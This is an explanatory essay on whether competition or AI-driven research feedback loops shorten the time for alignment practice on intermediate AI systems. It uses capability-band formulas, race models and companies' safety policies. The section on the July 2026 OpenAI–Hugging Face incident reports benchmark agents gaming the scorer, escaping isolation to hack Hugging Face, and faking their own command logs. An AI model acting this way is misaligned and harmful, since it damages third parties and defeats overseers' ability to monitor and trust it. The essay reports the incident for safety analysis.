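# Competition and AI Feedback Loops as Causes of Too Little Practice on Intermediate AI Systems

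## Intermediate capability levels and what practice on them is for

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Many plans for aligning very capable systems rely on practice with slightly weaker ones. Researchers study the weaker systems, find out what goes wrong while failures still do little harm, and apply the lessons to the next level of capability. These plans depend on the weaker systems existing, and on researchers having some time with them before stronger ones replace them. There may be few such systems, or only weeks to study each one, and people who expect this disagree about why.

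Practice time on intermediate AI systems is commonly explained as short for two reasons. One is competition, which makes developers hurry because a company that tests a model for longer may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. The other is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces stronger AI, which then speeds up the research further. This loop matters most during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts.

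The remedy for too little practice depends on the cause. If developers are rushing because of competition, an agreement to slow down removes their reason to rush. If the cause is the feedback loop, a developer with no rivals might still pass through several levels in a few months unless it limited its own AI-run research. Both causes can operate at once, since a company may run its feedback loop harder because a rival is close.

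### Three ways to lose a level

AI systems at an intermediate capability level are strong enough for researchers to learn a useful amount from them about dangerous systems, but not so strong that a failure could be irreversible. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, set this level rather high, at AI that modestly exceeds people on almost all economically meaningful tasks, and predicted that the period would last for years, if not decades. Useful practice can begin with weaker systems that beat people at some tasks and fail at others.

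Researchers can miss the chance to practice on systems at an intermediate capability level in three ways. Developers may skip the level entirely. They may build a system at that level but replace it within weeks. Or the system may exist for a good while, but researchers lack access to it or are too busy with other work.

The public record includes small cases of skipping and superseding. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, into a single scale. OpenAI's o1-mini led the index in September 2024 with 136.6 points, and the next model to lead it, OpenAI's o1, arrived in December with 142.7. The first model on Epoch AI's list to score between them was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, when o1 was already in use. The public therefore never had a system in that range when it would have been the most capable AI available. OpenAI presumably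 had unfinished versions in between, but only its own staff could study them. In a case of superseding, GPT-5.3 Codex led the index for exactly four weeks in early 2026 before GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it.

Practice time on a model runs only until stronger systems are in use. Researchers can go on studying the older model for years, but what they find then comes too late to shape its successor, which people are already using.

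Lack of access is harder to see from outside because it concerns models that companies keep to themselves. A developer can fix it by giving outsiders access, without slowing development, while restoring a skipped or superseded level requires someone to slow down.

### How long a band lasts

The time that the frontier spends in a band is the width of the band divided by the rate of progress:

T = w / v

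Here w is the width in points of capability and v is the rate in points per year. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the frontier of its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in text before answering. At that rate, a band 5 points wide lasts 5/14 of a year, or about 4.3 months. At twice the rate, it lasts about 2.1 months. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year, a rate at which the same band would have lasted ten months.

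The formula fits the recent past quite well. The frontier reached 150 points with GPT-5 in August 2025, then passed 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 160 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Those two five-point bands lasted about 4.1 and 4.4 months.

The doubled rate is also plausible. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174 in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the second score was above the earlier trend. The gain was 11.5 points in five months, or nearly 28 a year. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the first has an error margin of about three points either way, but they show that the two-month band is a realistic possibility.

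Where the rate changes inside the band, the simple division gives way to an integral:

T = ∫ dc / v(c), taken from the lower edge of the band to the upper edge

Each small step in capability, dc, takes time dc/v(c), where v(c) is the rate of progress at that level. If the rate rises evenly from 14 to 28 points a year across the five-point band, the band lasts about 3.0 months. Competition shortens practice time by raising v through the choices of rival companies. The feedback loop makes v rise with the level already reached, so the highest bands, where practice would be most relevant, are also the shortest.

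Nobody knows how wide the useful band is in index points, and five is only a convenient figure. Researchers also rarely get the whole of T. If outsiders gain access to a system two months after it enters the band, they have 2.3 months to practice when T is 4.3 months, but only a few days when T is 2.1 months. Doubling the speed of progress can therefore eliminate nearly all of outside researchers' practice time, even though it only halves T.

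### What practice should yield

Researchers want to practice on intermediate systems partly to see failures happen. The essay *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* argues that how often they can do so depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems appear first in systems that cannot cause a catastrophe, and ordinary companies work on these problems because they interfere with products. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did beforehand.

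Once researchers have seen a failure, they can try to fix it, and a fix is worth more once someone has tested it on a system able to get around it. Practice should also help developers prepare the next level, because systems in the band may be good enough to do alignment research themselves. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that for this to work, developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity. He thinks automated alignment research helps a lot with that. The condition is fairly modest, because at each stage developers only have to solve alignment for one step up, not for all time. But they have to meet it at every stage, so moving through one band too quickly can undo the plan.

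In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's conduct as a bet on this kind of practice. In this interpretation, the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there, and use its lead to do alignment research. A lead is the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's current capability. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

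Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the public case for practice in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that a pause in AI development, which people proposed as early as 2023, made little sense then because the models could not act coherently as agents in the world, nor deceive or cheat to any significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Developers would gain this time by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping.

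In terms of the intermediate band, Amodei claims that the frontier crossed the lower edge sometime between 2023 and 2026, and that time is worth much more above that edge than below it. The claim deserves scrutiny because he heads a company that would have had to stop in 2023. It also assumes that the useful work is done on actual models. Someone who thinks that what's missing is theory could have used the time in 2023 just as well.

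Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The other is an incident at OpenAI.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an agent (a running copy of a model that acts on its own over many steps) software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to reach a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each of them isolated.

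*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Many agents had unintentionally received impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, they came across traces of one another in a shared software repository and turned it into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it by July 13. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the scorer worked, and on July 11 they got their own code running on its servers.

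OpenAI did not notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20.

The episode was useful practice because it exposed a failure that no one had designed a test for and revealed some of the conditions that cause it. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and computing budget for a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. Forlini also reports that OpenAI now monitors the agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely and has strengthened the isolation of models under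 test. How well these repairs work will become clear only when stronger models encounter them.

The incident also shows how slowly lessons are learned. Seven weeks passed between July 8 and August 26, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. That time is over a third of a 4.3-month band and three quarters of a 2.1-month one, and it covers only the diagnosis. The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, also had limited access. They spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at a single week of activity. They had some AI help from an automatic classifier that sorted the messages, but Wijk and colleagues found it especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs.

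In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had assumed a few agents broke out separately, or one agent spawned several helpers, and that they were after the answer keys. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, or to work on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained a faked command, meaning that the log showed a different command from the one the computer ran. If a specialist in AI risk could be this wrong about models that already existed, then reasoning in advance is a weak substitute for examining the system itself.

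The July swarm did little economic damage, but Amodei warns about the upper edge of the band. He fears that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and that such a swarm might exist within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. If that timing is right, developers had perhaps two or three 4.3-month bands left in which to use what they had learned.

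### Whether the lessons carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long doubted that practice on intermediate systems can do what the plans require of it. Yudkowsky objects that developers cannot observe what a system would do if it could overpower them until it reaches the upper edge of the intermediate range and is able to. They test every fix below that edge under conditions that differ from the ones that matter, and if the first test under the real conditions goes badly, nobody survives to run another. More months below the edge would allow more tests, but still not under the real conditions.

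A related worry is that practice reveals only the failures developers can detect. The July agents left a large, readable record because they were trying to fool the scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have covered their tracks better if they had focused on human investigators, and she is not sure there will be another warning this clear. A developer who patches each failure it finds may end up with a system whose remaining failures are the ones it can't detect.

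Soares objects that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, because each step needs concepts that the previous step produced. Studying the behaviour of existing models, by contrast, is mostly work that many people can do in parallel. Suppose that alignment needs four sequential steps and that each takes five years. A thousand researchers with a superb model to study for four months would then complete only a small part of the first step. On this view, progress is limited by the calendar time left before dangerous AI arrives, whatever the capability level of the models available during that time, and hurrying toward intermediate systems to practise on them loses more than it gains.

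The usual reply concedes that practice may miss some failures but holds that it is still worth having. More time lowers the risk as long as there is some chance that it would uncover the last fatal flaw. To call that time worthless, one would have to be almost certain that an undetectable flaw remains. This soundly answers the claim that practice is useless, but it leaves open how much practice helps, and practice may reduce a large risk only slightly.

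The incident offers some evidence both for and against carry-over. Six months earlier, by Cotra's account, the typical case of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the trainers did not intend) was a single agent that edited its own tests or opened a file of answers. Anyone who had studied those cases would have expected agents to cheat on impossible tasks in July, but not to use a message board, divide up the work or doctor logs. The kind of failure carried over from one level to the next, but its form changed, so a fix aimed at the old form, such as locking the answer file, would have done nothing to stop the new one.

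One reply to the argument from sequence is that AI can do some of the research itself, faster than people can, which shortens the steps. Sceptics answer that an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research will be about equally able to do capabilities research, so the help will arrive just as time runs out. But the timing may not be that close. Systems that automate half of both kinds of work would come earlier, and a developer can decide which kind to give them, though a developer with a rival close behind might not choose alignment.

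Informed people disagree widely about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes a year or two would help a great deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* lists as a crucial open question whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that cannot be done in parallel.

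The two explanations of short practice time matter less toward the long end of that range. If lessons from intermediate systems do not carry over, four months of practice is hardly better than two, and it makes little difference whether competition or AI feedback loops removed the other two. If the work needs decades in sequence, both causes still bring the deadline closer, but undoing either one would recover only months when years are missing. The dispute over causes matters in practice only if lessons carry over at least in part and some months or a few years of extra practice would be enough to use them.

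## How competition between developers shortens practice

The competition explanation compares the world as it is with one in which a developer has no rivals and expects none. The algorithms, the chips and the AI research assistants are the same in both. The explanation holds that the developer without rivals would spend longer at each capability level. Since a band of width w lasts w / v, rivalry costs

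lost practice time = w / v₀ − w / v₁

where v₁ is the rate of progress with rivals and v₀ is the rate the same developer would choose without them. If a lone developer would have chosen 10 points a year instead of the recent 14, a five-point band would last 6 months instead of 4.3, and rivalry would take away 1.7 months.

The figure of 10 is invented. The true v₀ would not be zero, since a company without rivals would still want customers and discoveries soon, but nobody can observe it because the leading developers all have rivals. The evidence that competition shortens practice is therefore indirect. It comes from theory about how rivals change a developer's choices, and from what companies have done and said when they shortened a test or loosened a promise.

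### From rivalry to lost practice

Competition can shorten the time the frontier spends in a capability band. It can also make that time less useful by leaving fewer systems to study or fewer people free to study them.

Spending on chips and staff shortens the time available for practice. A developer that expects a large prize for arriving first buys more chips and hires more researchers, so the frontier moves faster. Economists have modelled such contests since the patent-race papers of 1979 and 1980. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI and splits the pressure to race into three parts: companies prefer profits sooner, they leave others to bear some of the harm from a disaster, and they want to win the contest. Only the wish to win is sure to disappear if there are no rivals, so competition cannot be assumed to explain all of the growth in AI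 spending. The paper also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Rivalry could therefore speed up the frontier even if total budgets stayed flat. Neither result shows how much of the companies' actual spending comes from rivalry.

Larger steps between models would reduce the number of systems in a band. A developer that has fallen behind may prefer one big jump past the leader to several small improvements that each leave it second. If new models arrive in equal steps of s points, and s is larger than the band's width, the chance that no model lands in the band is

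1 − w / s

If each new model is 7 points above the last, a five-point band has a 29% chance of containing no model, whereas steps of 2.5 points would put two models in it. The rate of progress can be the same in both cases. There is little evidence that rivals have made the steps larger, although a trailing company might understandably want a bigger jump.

Testing is an obvious place to save time, because every week of it delays sales and a rival may launch in that week. The effect on practice time depends on whether the next model has to wait for the tests. If a developer is already building the next model while it tests the current one, a shorter test may not bring the successor forward. It does move some study of the current model to after launch, when any flaws already affect the public. If the next model has to wait, perhaps because the current one will help to build it, every week cut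 from testing leaves one week less to practice on intermediate systems.

Some tests are too slow for the current pace of AI development. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February 2026, it described a large wet-lab trial, an experiment in a biology laboratory, which it had supported to learn whether its models made biological weapons more likely. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. This account clearly describes a developer running out of practice time, but it doesn't show that competition caused the pace.

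A developer can also lose practice without shortening its schedule, by moving researchers away from safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition pushes companies to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities and fending off adversaries, leaving less for safety research. The paper distinguishes the capability frontier from the "safety range", meaning the capabilities that safety research can handle. When the frontier is about to leave that range, somebody has to hold capabilities back. Some safety methods work only while capabilities stay within certain limits, so even a team that loses no staff may find that its methods no longer apply. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also much less useful if the developer will go ahead regardless of the results.

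Secrecy keeps outsiders from studying a system that already exists. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified a dangerous capability in its own system. Warning the people who could defend against the danger also reveals that the laboratory's research has advanced, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. More advanced laboratories lose more from this response, so in the model they withhold warnings more often, and outsiders are least likely to hear about the systems they most need to know about.

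Ding shows that voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk, even though they spur the rival, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would keep quiet if it expected a warning to increase the risk. If someone pays laboratories to warn, they may do so even when the rival's effort to catch up adds more risk than the warning removes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already raised the underlying worry that, because results on dangerous capabilities tend to track a model's overall strength, developers who see a competitor's results may learn that they are behind and sacrifice safety to catch up.

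Rivalry is only one reason for restricted access. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Companies can also admit a few outsiders without revealing everything to competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes evaluators from four organisations working in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and on what they may publish. This helps four groups to practise, but most researchers still have to wait for the release.

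### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal account of how rivals make each other less cautious. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

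A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to e = 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so the maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

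Take two teams that know each other's strength. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9. If A chose complete safety, its score would be 0.2, and B could beat it while still keeping a safety level of almost 0.7. A therefore has to cut its precautions until B no longer gains by cutting its own. With an enmity of 0.5, that happens when A's safety is 0.6:

- A's score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.
- To match it, B would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to B.
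- Letting A win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 to B, so B gains nothing by fighting on.

The stronger team, A, wins with a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, B gets nothing from A's success and will compete until it has no precautions left. A then has to lower its safety to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%. Without a competitor, A would have chosen complete safety. In general, the winner's safety equals the gap in capability between the two best teams divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

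When no team knows even its own capability, the calculation is different. Suppose every team has safety s and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which it does one time in n, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

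s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

Adding teams lowers safety (s) because a team's carelessness only matters if it wins, so a team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful. Stronger enmity also lowers s because it makes losing worse. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.5, s is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for µ = 1.5, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might draw:

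| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Risk rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because that knowledge can give them a reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak sees that it can win only by being reckless, and a leader that knows a rival is close sees that it may lose the race if it is cautious. A team without this information has no such reason to gamble.

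The pattern has exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. More teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a lot and capabilities are private. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

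These results assume that the only disadvantage of complete safety is falling behind rivals, so a team with no rivals always chooses it. The model therefore assumes what the competition explanation has to establish, that developers become cautious again once their rivals are gone. It also assumes that a disaster destroys everything for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, calls this disaster existential. A company that expected to survive its own failures would lose less by cutting precautions, so it would presumably cut more.

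The race also happens only once. Teams choose their safety level, one AI appears, and nobody learns from a weaker system on the way. To apply the model to practice time, we can reasonably read s as the amount of useful practice a team completes before it builds the next system. But in a real race, companies compete again at every level, can watch each other and can make agreements, so the effect of information may reverse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose over time how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to sustain a slower pace. Knowing that a rival is close can make a company hurry, but a company that can't see its rival's capabilities can't tell whether the rival is keeping to a slowdown.

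Experiments give the theory modest support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players behaved less safely when they were behind, much as weak teams do in the model. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis, and their races were short and simple. Every version of the experiment also included a rival, so it cannot show how much more safely players would have behaved alone.

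### Shortened tests and loosened promises

Companies' weakened promises are better documented than their cuts to testing time. The clearest report of such cuts concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently been getting only days to assess new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3 for days. Testers complained that they had fewer resources and that testing was less thorough. One told the newspaper that this was the time to be more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

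If the sources were right, testing time before release fell, but the reason is less certain. Unnamed people said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI gave its own explanation four days later in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), writing that reasoning techniques let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep pace. A small update to a known model may need less than six months of study, and automation allows more tests per day. Neither point fully addresses the complaint from testers that their work had become worse.

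Under the same document, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. A competitor's conduct can now lower OpenAI's standards, but the clause did not by itself shorten any test. The clause may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

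Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped an implied commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger threshold. The policy's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" along with weak regulation.

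No one has shown that the change caused any model to be studied less. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. A footnote in the old policy, they add, already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and Williams and Freund had doubted it would ever pause. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

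Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until the company can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant. This bears directly on the competition explanation because Anthropic is stating in advance that it would take longer without close rivals. However, the promise is only a statement of intent, and the company itself judges when the condition applies.

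Later in 2026, companies slowed down even though they still had rivals. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work. Constantin estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a cancelled release in September. Anthropic then postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Nine months before this decision, Anthropic had said that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

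These decisions refute the strongest version of the competition explanation, in which a company in a race can never wait. They fit quite well with a weaker version, in which a company may accept some delay once the danger is plain, but less than it would without competitors. The cancelled release also shows why announcements are a poor guide to practice time. Keeping a finished model from the public protects people from it, but it adds practice only if researchers can study the model inside the company and the company delays the next one.

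### Frequent small releases

Competition may also produce more intermediate systems. A company with close rivals has good reason to release each improvement as soon as it is ready, because a model held back for six months may be worthless by then. A company without rivals can save its improvements for one large launch, or keep its best models for internal use. Rivals also build their systems differently, so researchers can check whether a failure comes from one company's methods or appears in every company's systems.

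Suppose progress runs at 14 points a year. A developer that releases twice a year takes steps of 7 points and may skip a five-point band. One that releases every two months takes steps of about 2.3 points and puts two or three models into the band. Researchers can then watch a failure change form from one model to the next. The July incident showed that this can happen within months. Small steps also make a developer less likely to cross the upper edge of the band by accident.

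Recent evidence partly supports this argument. OpenAI's 2025 framework described more frequent model improvements, which is consistent with GPT-5.3 Codex holding the lead for four weeks. But OpenAI attributed the faster schedule to reasoning techniques, so competition may have contributed too little to it to support the full argument.

With 2.3-point steps, there are more systems and each leads for two months, but the band as a whole lasts no longer than before. Frequent releases benefit quick tests that researchers can repeat on every model, but not a slow study like the wet-lab trial. If rivalry also raises the rate of progress to 28 points a year, a developer must release every month to keep its steps at 2.3 points, and the band lasts half as long. The counter-argument is therefore strong against the claim that rivalry makes developers skip levels, but weak against the claim that rivalry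 makes them move through levels faster.

Public releases may not show the real steps either, since companies also run unreleased models, such as the research model in the July incident. If companies use their strongest systems internally to build the next ones, the public sees small steps but not the ones that matter for practice.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei accepts that commercial competition can lower safety standards, but thinks a company can also use it to raise them. He calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his account, a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and its competitors copy the practice because employees, customers and the press start to ask for it. The idea, as he describes it, has nothing to do with building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

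Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that companies copy each other. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done so. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

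Amodei also concedes that, although the strategy works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) builds his objection on this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing toward both safer practices and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that it draws others into both races. He thinks the "top" Anthropic has reached on safety is still "woefully inadequate". If so, competitors who match it end up with inadequate safeguards and a faster race. He likes the hiring mechanism, but notes that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

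The dispute is partly about what competitors copy. A published filter that blocks questions about weapons makes a model safer to release, but it doesn't give anyone more time with that model before a stronger one arrives. To lengthen practice, companies would have to copy each other's delays or agree to delay. The frameworks that spread after 2023 contained conditions for holding models back, so the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment matters more for the length of practice than the safeguards the company left unchanged.

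Amodei weakens his own case for leading when he says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz argues from this that a company slightly behind the frontier could keep some of its influence over others' safety practices without pushing the frontier forward. Amodei replies in general terms that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Neither estimates how much influence a company would lose by giving up first place, or how much practice time everyone would gain.

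## How AI that does AI research shortens practice

The feedback explanation compares the actual world with one that has the same rivals, chips and budgets, but where people still do all the research that leads to better AI. According to this explanation, developers move through each capability band faster once AI does much of the research, and even a single developer in no hurry could do so. The practice time lost is again the difference in how long a band lasts at the two rates of progress. If people alone would have advanced the frontier by 14 points a year and AI triples that, a five-point band lasts 1.4 months instead of 4.3.

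AI that does AI research can shorten practice even when a developer is in no hurry. Suppose a company without rivals needs a year to build each new system, and its safety staff spend that year studying the current one. They get a year of practice without anyone planning it, because the research is slow. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the next system is ready in about five weeks. To keep its year of practice, the company would have to hold the next system back for the other 47 weeks.

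### The loop, step by step

The loop has four steps:

1. A developer finishes training a model that can do research. The chips that trained it are now free to run copies of it.
2. The copies write code, design and run experiments, and judge the results.
3. Some of the results improve the developer's software, which here means everything except the chips: algorithms, training data, and the tools that surround a model.
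4. With better software, the same chips can run more copies or train a more capable model, so the next round starts with a larger or abler workforce.

The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

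That last assumption may fail at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that the first systems able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But each gain in efficiency would reduce the thinking time needed, so the effective workforce would soon grow.

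The loop also runs before AI can do all the research, but more weakly. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. The last few tasks matter a great deal because automating them removes that limit.

Better chips could feed the loop too, but factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can use improved software almost at once. Most of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by better algorithms and data, without more or better chips.

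A faster loop could also make the remaining practice less useful. Researchers learn a lot about a system by building it, and they lose that experience when AI does the building. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. AI's help with safety research could make up for this only if people can still tell whether that research is good.

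### When the loop accelerates

Two forces determine whether each round of the loop is faster than the last. The number of AI researchers grows as software improves, but further improvements become harder to find. Economists summarise the balance between these forces as the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient.

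For any r, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before. Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and research output is proportional to effort. Software that is twice as efficient then supports twice as many AI researchers, so they supply the effort twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

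When r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows down. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next ones take:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |

If each intermediate band is two doublings wide and r = 2, researchers' practice time halves with each band, from 10.2 months in the first to 5.1 in the second and 2.6 in the third. With r = 0.8, practice time rises from 13.1 months in the first band to 18.6 in the second.

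If the series for r = 2 went on forever, it would fit an infinite number of doublings into about 20.5 months, which is impossible. Some problems have to be solved one after another, and chips can only run so fast. There must also be a limit to how much software can get out of a fixed number of chips, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the first systems that can do all AI research, since humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible. If the limit is much higher, the series could hold for many doublings before breaking down.

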